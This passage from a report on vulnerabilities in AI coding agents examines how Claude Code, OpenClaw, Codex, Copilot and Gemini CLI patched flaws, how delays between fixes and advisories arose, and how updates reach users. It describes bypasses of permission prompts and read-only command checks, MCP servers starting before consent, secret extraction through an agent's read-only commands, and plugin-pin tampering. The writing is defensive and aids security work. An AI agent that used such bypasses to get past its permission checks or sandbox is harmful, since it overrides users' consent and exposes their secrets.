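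NIST has not reversed its April decision. On 12 August it published 30 questions about how to modernise the NVD with AI and automation, and took comments until 13 October. It wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated" (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). A model could plausibly do much of the enrichment, such as matching product names. Choosing between "none" and "passive" for an agent tool is harder to automate because the experts disagree.

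CISA followed on 22 September with a plan for the CVE Program itself. It covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, describes data quality as its central concern. The plan sets no targets or deadlines. O'Flaherty, writing two months later, expects little to change for businesses in the short term, and some flaws still get a CVE at once while others wait for months.

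## What do patches change, and do they reach the users?

An advisory usually gives the number of the first safe version. A reader can't tell from that number alone how thoroughly the developers fixed the flaw or how many users have the fixed version.

### Five kinds of fix

Most of the patches described so far add a case the developers had missed, replace the design, make an action wait for the user's consent, remove a feature or improve a warning. The table gives one patch of each kind and what was found later in the same part of the program.

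| What the patch does | Example | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the missed case | OpenClaw 2026.2.23 handles BusyBox and Toybox when it saves an approval | Another flaw with the same two programs, open until 2026.4.12 |
| Replaces the design | Claude Code 1.0.93 has an allowlist behind its read-only check instead of a denylist | A parsing error that let `find` skip the prompt until 2.0.72 |
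| Makes an action wait for consent | Claude Code 1.0.111 starts a project's MCP servers only after the trust dialog | A bug that silently enabled a project's servers, open until 2.1.69 |
| Removes a feature | Claude Code no longer reads company rules from an old Windows folder | No known flaw |
| Improves a warning | Claude Code 1.0.87 has a clearer trust dialog | A new dialog in version 2.1 that doesn't mention MCP servers |

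Patches that add the missed case to the check last the shortest time. OpenClaw published three separate notices about different ways of writing `sort` options, and in August its list also included one about a PowerShell option. Each patch dealt with the spelling somebody had reported.

Replacing the design worked better, but only partly in Claude Code. Four of the eight bypasses in RyotaK's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (2026) relied on options or features that the developers had forgotten to block, the kind of gap that an allowlist closes. The `find` flaw was a parsing error, which an allowlist doesn't prevent. OpenClaw's switch to an allowlist for its settings function has held up better. Three notices about that function preceded the switch, and none of the later OpenClaw notices in this survey concerns it.

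Anthropic applied the third kind of fix to one start-up step at a time: MCP servers, then `git status`, then other Git commands, then requests to the model's provider. Any step the developers overlooked, or added later, could still run too early. *Claude Code Changelog*, a Japanese-language site that summarises the release notes, lists a fix from 5 March 2026, about six months after version 1.0.111, for a bug that silently enabled every server in a project's list on first use. One fix would be enough if the tool did nothing with a folder until the user answered.

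Removing a feature leaves nothing to bypass, but it can also leave users less protected. The Windows folder held managed settings, the rules a company's administrators set for every employee's copy. Anthropic's changelog lists the removal as a breaking change and gives the new location. Anthropic may have made the change because ordinary Windows accounts can usually create folders in the old location but not in the new one. If an administrator missed the changelog entry, the rules would presumably have stopped applying on the company's machines.

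Removing a tool also stops only the attacks that use it. After Anthropic removed shell access from its automated GitHub agent, Elad Meged of Novee still extracted secrets through commands that only read files.

A better warning doesn't change what the program does, and the next redesign can undo it.

Later advisories are an imperfect test of what patches change, because they appear only where somebody looks for flaws. Many researchers have studied OpenClaw's command check, but perhaps nobody has examined Claude Code's Windows folders.

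Fixing a flaw in one product also doesn't fix it in others. On 12 January 2026, RyotaK described how Claude Code had accepted shortened option names and a little-known use of Bash variables. OpenClaw patched its own flaw with shortened options about six weeks later, and GitHub disclosed the Bash variable flaw in Copilot CLI in March.

### Fixes that arrive before the advisory

Claude Code normally updates itself. When Anthropic disclosed the flaw in the read-only check on 3 December 2025, it noted that users with automatic updates already had the fix, according to GitLab. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Changelog* dates version 1.0.88 to 22 August 2025, and Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code vulnerabilities* dates version 1.0.113 to 13 September. Anthropic must have released the fixed version, 1.0.93, between those dates, 81 to 103 days before the disclosure.

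The gaps between fix and notice were shorter for the three flaws that Check Point reported, but one was probably longer than Check Point's dates suggest. Check Point dates the fix for the MCP flaw to 22 September, 11 days before the notice. By Snyk's dates, the fixed version, 1.0.111, was out by 13 September, at least 20 days before the notice.

Such delays put people who update by hand at risk. RyotaK's article reproduces several of the old check's text patterns, so outsiders can evidently read that part of Claude Code. An attacker who compared releases in September could have noticed that Anthropic had rewritten the check and worked out why, while users still on an older version would have heard nothing about the flaw until December.

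Anthropic has forced every copy older than 1.0.24 to update. So when it disclosed the overly broad list of safe commands on 18 August 2025, it could say that current users were unaffected, according to GitLab. Forcing an update is the most reliable way to deliver a fix, but it gives no choice to users who had a reason to keep the old version.

### Who doesn't get the update

Some teams pin an agent tool to one release so that everyone gets the same behaviour, but a pinned copy goes out of date quickly. Snyk lists eight releases of Claude Code from 13 to 19 September 2025. By 3 December 2026, Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* listed version 2.1.335, which is 156 version numbers after the one that fixed Plugin4Shell in June.

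Pinning a version can be reasonable because updates can also introduce flaws. For example, the Git weakness returned to Claude Code in June 2026 after an earlier fix. But a pinned copy keeps its old flaws, which advisories eventually make public.

On managed machines, a company's security rules may block the update. Amazon told ITPro that the component with the symbolic link flaw in Amazon Q Developer updates automatically "unless the customer's network configuration prevents it". Companies have good reason to restrict programs that download and install new code, but their administrators then have to deliver each fix themselves. They have particular reason to do so quickly because a flaw can weaken the company's own rules. Until version 2.1.74 of Claude Code, released in March 2026, a user's allow rules could override a company rule that required a prompt.

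Build servers, which run automated jobs such as GitHub workflows, often start each job on a fresh machine. An update that an agent tool installs during one job doesn't carry over to the next, so the workflow file determines which version runs. If the file names an unpatched version, every job runs with the flaw.

Updating the tool may not be enough either, because the workflow file also sets what the agent can read and which tokens it has. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee still found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had fixed the flaws it discovered.

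Developers who update by hand often rely on alerts. In 2026 GitHub's Dependabot alerts came later because GitHub took longer to review the advisories behind them. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) reports that the median time from a project's own notice to the reviewed entry in GitHub's database was 0.4 days for entries that appeared in January 2026, 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. GitHub blames the volume of advisories. In May it reviewed 1,560, more than five times its usual monthly number, and by 23 September OpenClaw alone had 629 reviewed entries.

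The delay mostly affects people who build software on a library such as LangChain, because Dependabot checks the packages a project lists, not the programs on a developer's laptop.

### Four vendors and one flaw

In June 2026, AIR told four vendors about Plugin4Shell, the flaw that let an attacker replace the code of a pinned plugin. The flaw and the reporter were the same for all four vendors, so their responses are unusually easy to compare.

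| Product | Fix | What users could learn from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nothing in the release notes |
| Codex | 0.146.0, released before 7 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September | GitHub's statement that its own hosting platform blocks the attack |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Advice to move to Google's newer agent, Antigravity |

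Anthropic was the fastest, but users had no way to know there was a fix. The technology site Digital Matters read the nine release notes for 2.1.179 and found entries on dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but none on the pin check. Someone who reads the notes to decide whether to update could reasonably have skipped that version. AIR's public report came 93 days later. OpenAI took longer but left some record of the fix in its changelog. The date in the table comes from *Agent Plugins 1.0* (Vaughan, 2026), which reports that the next version, 0.147.0, came out on 7 August.

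By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE. A scanner that checks only for CVEs would miss it, although AIR rates it as high severity. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July, so it could have assigned a CVE itself.

GitHub's position is the hardest to defend. According to Digital Matters, the documentation for Copilot's command-line version says that later changes to a repository's branches don't affect a pinned plugin. AIR's attack broke that guarantee, so by the usual test this is a vulnerability. GitHub's reply covers only plugins stored on its own platform. Digital Matters found no fix listed in Copilot's changelog on 27 September, and GitHub doesn't seem to have announced one since.

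On 6 August, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cursor's maker and the web company Vercel published a common plugin format, which makes plugins easier to share between products. Vaughan lists six products that supported it at launch, including Codex and Copilot. The same package can therefore reach both agents that check the pin and agents that don't.

Until there is a fix, a company that uses Copilot can restrict plugins to those from GitHub, though AIR points out that this blocks other hosts Copilot officially supports.

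That restriction doesn't help users of Gemini CLI. Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the program, which it is retiring for most users, so every remaining copy will stay vulnerable. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack defeats. It therefore avoids this flaw, but it also can't offer the guarantee that pinning was meant to give. Google had also announced no fix for the two sandbox flaws that Pillar Security reported in Antigravity.

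### Fixes written with AI agents

Developers increasingly use coding agents to write the patches too. Segal and colleagues looked for evidence of this in reviewed GitHub advisories for all kinds of software, not only agent tools.

They downloaded all 35,774 reviewed advisories on 23 September 2026 and searched the full histories of 7,643 related repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace in the commits, which are the saved changes that make up a project's history:

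- The author is a known agent account.
- The commit message credits an agent, for example as a co-author.
- The commit adds an instruction file for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`.
- The commit adds an agent's configuration files.

An advisory counted only if it linked to a commit with one of these traces. Two of the researchers then checked the matches by hand and removed 29 of 498 advisories, all of which had matched a person named Devin rather than the coding agent of the same name.

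The remaining 469 advisories are a small but fast-growing share of the total. The share was 0.05% in 2024, 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026 up to the collection date. In July, August and September 2026 it was between 6.4% and 9.9%. In 448 of the advisories, the commit credited an agent. For the other 21, the only evidence is that the commit added instructions or settings for one. Claude appears in 306 of the 448, Copilot in 57, Cursor in 42 and Codex in 12, but these figures partly reflect which tools add a credit to their commits.

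These numbers don't measure how much code the agents wrote. Anyone can add a co-author line to a commit message or leave one out, and some ways of merging changes delete it. The linked commit may also be a test or a release note rather than the fix. Many advisories link to no commit but still count in the total, so the true share is probably higher. Part of the growth may come from more developers crediting their agents.

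The study also doesn't show whether the patches are good. Segal and colleagues didn't check whether the patched components needed another advisory later, which would be the most useful thing to know. In this group, 53.1% of advisories are high or critical severity, about the same as the 50.3% among other advisories from the same months.

The study also can't show whether agents speed up repairs. GitHub took an average of 21.95 days to review advisories with signs of an agent and 19.45 days to review others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. These times are measured from when the advisory becomes public, which is often after the developers have written the patch.

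### After an advisory

A user or administrator who learns of a flaw has four things to do.

1. Find every copy and its version. For Claude Code, the command is `claude --version`, according to All Things How. The same person may have another copy in a code editor, a container or a workflow. It is worth checking the first safe version in the vendor's own notice, because databases sometimes get it wrong. GCVE's entry for one Codex flaw, for example, lists the repaired version as vulnerable.
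2. Update and restart. `claude update` installs the newest Claude Code, but a program that is already running usually keeps its old code until it restarts. Amazon tells its customers to reload the code editor. If there is no fix, the user can switch off the affected feature, which for Gemini CLI means removing its plugins.
3. Replace any key the flaw could have exposed. The owner should revoke the old key at once but enter the new one only after the update, or it may leak in the same way.
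4. Review the settings the old version left behind. An update replaces the program and usually leaves the user's settings and the project's files alone, so a hook, an MCP server or a provider address that an attacker added may still be there. In Claude Code the main places to look are `.claude/settings.json` and `.mcp.json`.

Saved approvals also need review because OpenClaw's patches changed how the program saves "always allow" answers but don't necessarily delete the overly broad entries that earlier versions saved. A plugin that an attacker swapped before the Plugin4Shell fix may remain installed, so it is safer to remove plugins from outside GitHub and reinstall them with the patched version.

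Administrators have to check the build servers separately. Novee advises companies to review their workflows and limit what each token can do, so that the next flaw in the same agent exposes less.
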